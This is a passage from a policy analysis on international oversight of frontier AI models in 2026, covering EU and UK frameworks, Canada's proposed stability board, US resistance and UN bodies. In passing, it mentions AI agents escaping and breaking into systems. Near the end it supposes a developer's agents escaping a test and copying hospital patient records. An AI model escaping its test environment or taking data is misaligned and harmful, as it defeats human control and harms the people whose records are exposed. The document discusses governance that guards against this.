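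The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository that might hold test methods and benchmarks. A Dutch official could then read a Canadian result without guessing how the evaluators had set up the test. Teige (2026) reported in *Finland’s AI Safety Push* that they would also share warnings about serious incidents.

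The declaration is firmer than the Call about companies. Under it, they must strictly comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. In Finland, France and the Netherlands, this points to the AI Act. Where national authorities have set no standard for frontier models, companies have nothing to comply with. The word "recognized" also allows a government to accept standards that companies or private bodies wrote.

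OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they have now made voluntary promises both to Trump and to the governments that signed the declaration. Other major American developers, including Google, Meta and SpaceX, signed only the Accord, and no Chinese company signed the declaration. The declaration also relies on the international network of testing institutes to make results comparable, but the American and British governments, whose institutes are the network's most experienced members, did not sign it.

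### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada wants a permanent body, the Technology Stability Board. By September, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed an AI safety organisation with his international counterparts (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he told reporters that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

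Prime Minister Mark Carney has also taken the case for shared oversight to China. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he proposed ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. He and President Xi Jinping agreed to strengthen cooperation, but the Canadian account of their meeting gave no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). In Europe, the open letter that Uuk summarises asked EU leaders to back the board.

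The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set up that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to bring together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, including those of the United States, Britain, the EU and China. No treaty gives it power over anyone. Its members agree on standards, put them into their own rules and review one another's progress. Each year it lists the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital.

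It is unclear how closely Canada means to copy the financial board. An AI board might list the models that need the strictest tests and leave each government to impose those tests. Washington should find that easier to accept than a global regulator. But the financial board works because its members already had legal power over their banks. Britain has no such power over frontier developers and Washington has very little, so the new board's standards would bind companies in the EU and perhaps California, but would be only advisory in Britain.

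### Why Washington refuses

Trump rejected global AI regulation at talks with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. He warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had given the Security Council a fuller explanation on 23 September. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he said worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain AI with a new global structure. He also offered allies a share in the technology's benefits. The Center on International Cooperation notes that he accepted international discussion so long as it did not "drift toward global governance". Kratsios had told the Council much the same a year earlier, so the break-ins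 do not seem to have changed the American position.

That position has serious arguments behind it. Most frontier developers are American, so a global rule would burden the United States more than countries that have none. Inspectors would need access to American laboratories to check compliance, and some might pass on what they learned. If China signed and then cheated, American companies would have slowed down for nothing. Treaties are also slow, while developers release a new generation of models every few months.

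These are good reasons to avoid a global treaty that nobody can verify. They are much weaker reasons to avoid an agreement among allies to report incidents, which would reveal few secrets and slow nobody down. The argument about innovation also depends on whether the rules cover a developer's rivals. A developer that spends a month testing can fall behind rivals that release their models without it. If all of them have to test, they all move more slowly but none falls behind because of it, which is probably why some chief executives are asking for rules.

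Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported that Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, asked the Council for licensing, under which a developer would need permission for a frontier model. Amodei's requests were more modest. He wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Even these would require governments to give up some freedom, which Washington has not offered to do.

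### What Washington accepts instead

The administration does take part in some international work on AI. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, the leaders pledged to coordinate more closely on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that they also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models.

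Such a scheme would let a British or German bank, for example, use a strong American model to find holes in its software before criminals did. But Washington could withdraw access at will, as it briefly did with UK AISI's early access to new models that September. Partners might even hesitate to regulate American companies for fear of losing their place in the scheme.

The United States also made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation mentions as separate from the UN's work. The deal suggests that the Trump administration is willing to cooperate where it can choose its partners, limit the subject and leave when it likes. If it can discuss incidents with China, its main rival, it could presumably discuss them with the EU too.

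### Brussels looks to Congress

Von der Leyen argued to the Americans at Evian that both sides gain from adopting AI faster and from introducing powerful models safely, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. The Commission fears that competition is pushing developers to release models without enough testing. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and will probably happen again.

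These arguments did not persuade Trump. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global pact, hoping a weaker president and public anger at technology companies would help, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, but that it would take time.

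The Congress that convenes in January 2027 could do much without a treaty. It could require developers to let CAISI test frontier models before release, or to report serious incidents within days. It could also fund CAISI's work with foreign institutes, question officials and executives in public hearings, and refuse to override state laws such as SB 53. A federal law that resembled the EU's Code would bring US and EU rules closer together.

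However, Trump could veto such a law. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to reach the president, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes. In December 2020 Trump vetoed, for reasons unrelated to AI, the annual defence bill that required NIST to write its AI risk management framework, and Congress overrode him days later. Democrats could similarly try to attach testing rules to a bill that Trump or his party cannot easily do without.

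Only the president and the officials who act for him can negotiate and conclude an agreement with the European Union on behalf of the United States. Members of Congress can meet European officials and pass resolutions urging a deal. The midterms therefore improve the chances of American rules on frontier AI more than those of an international agreement, though Congress cannot make the administration enforce a new law vigorously.

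### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly established two new bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, much as Bengio's report does, but the whole UN membership has a say in who sits on it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where all governments can discuss policy. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres saying the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from".

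Neither body can make rules. They matter mainly to countries that have no testing institute and no seat in the G7. Kenya's health ministry, for example, can consult the panel's account of escaped AI agents without relying on OpenAI's.

The United States has opposed even this. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while America's European allies voted in favour. American officials called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

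Guterres wants the two bodies to lead to something stronger. In November he called for common baselines for frontier systems and methods for checking risks, and for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight". He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which earned public trust because governments held their makers to account.

The Security Council is the only part of the UN that could quickly impose duties on every country. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could do something similar for AI models that help people make such weapons. France argued at the September meeting that AI makes dangerous expertise in these fields easier to get, which would bring it within the Council's remit. But the United States, like China, Russia, Britain and France, can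 veto any such resolution.

At that meeting, British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said that governments could not ignore the companies' warnings "because they are right". Britain and the EU therefore agree that the risk justifies international rules, though they are pursuing them through different texts. They disagree with Washington about whether to have such rules at all.

### What would an agreement need?

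Any agreement would have to settle which models it covers, who tests them, how to check developers' claims, and what happens when a developer breaks the rules. The three already have some compatible practices, but they have the fewest in areas where an agreement would require the biggest concessions.

| Need | EU | UK | US | Compatible today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold | 10^25 operations | None in law | None in federal law; 10^26 in California | Partly |
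| Testers with access | Legal powers, but no publicly known tests before release | Tests before release, if companies agree | The same as in the UK | Between the US and UK |
| A way to check claims | Can demand documents and run evaluations | Only what companies let it test | Company audits promised under the White House Accord | No |
| Consequences | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal | None specific to frontier AI | State penalties; federal export controls | No |

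A computing threshold would be the easiest part to agree on. Any model above California's figure is also above the EU's, so an agreement could start at 10^26 operations without changing either law. That threshold would miss smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones. A sounder method would use computing power only to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which ones need stricter treatment. The American and British institutes already have some suitable tests, such as the 32-step attack on a practice network. But someone would have to decide which results call for stricter treatment, such as completing the attack in half of all attempts, and governments have put off such decisions since the Seoul summit.

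Permission is a bigger obstacle to coordinating on testing than method. In principle, officials in London, Washington and Brussels could all use the results of one British test, but only if the developer agreed to share them and the US government did not ask it to withhold them.

Checking claims is harder, because officials need to know that a developer released the same model it tested. One possible method is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The tester could record the fingerprint and give it to the other governments. After release, an auditor inside the company could calculate it again and report whether the two match, so no government would have to hold the model. This would not detect looser filters around an unchanged model, or a stronger model that the company had kept secret. To find a secret model, inspectors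 would need records of how the company's data centres used their chips, and none of the three has a routine way of getting them.

The three differ most in the consequences companies face for failing to meet safety requirements. The American export controls on Anthropic's models were as drastic as anything in the AI Act, but officials applied them case by case under a law not written for AI safety. An agreement could leave penalties to each government, as the Financial Stability Board does. Companies would then face the same tests in all three jurisdictions, but the penalties for failing them would vary widely.

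### With the United States or without it

The EU, Britain, Canada, Norway and others could go ahead without Washington and require tests and incident reports for every frontier model sold in their markets, wherever the developer is based. American companies would have a strong reason to comply, since few could afford to lose those customers. For the EU, this would mostly extend existing rules, while Britain would need a new AI law. Washington might respond with tariffs or ask its companies to withhold information.

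The other option is a voluntary agreement that includes the United States. It could cover models still in development and give Europeans warnings that they now get late or not at all. However, any government or company could stop cooperating without penalty. The Seoul commitments are a discouraging precedent because several companies failed to honour them.

Suppose that in 2028 an American developer's agents escape during a test and copy patient records from hospitals in Leeds and Lyon. If Britain and the EU had a binding agreement without the United States, both could demand a report and fine the developer for hiding the incident, if their laws covered unreleased models. They could not order it to stop the test. If they had a voluntary agreement with the United States, CAISI might hear of the escape within hours and warn both governments while the agents were still active. But if the developer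 kept quiet to protect its reputation, or the White House told CAISI to wait, the hospitals might get no official notice of the theft.

For accidents during development, American participation matters more than legal force, because the models and the people who can stop them are mostly in the United States. Legal force matters more for models already on sale, because a government can keep a product out of its own market without other countries' help, and a binding rule is harder to ignore than a promise.

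The two could coexist, with European and perhaps British law covering products and a separate arrangement with Washington covering warnings. They might conflict, since a developer that expects a warning to lead to a European fine has a reason not to send it. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by letting American pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The EU would have to decide whether it wanted early warnings enough to offer OpenAI or Anthropic similar leniency.
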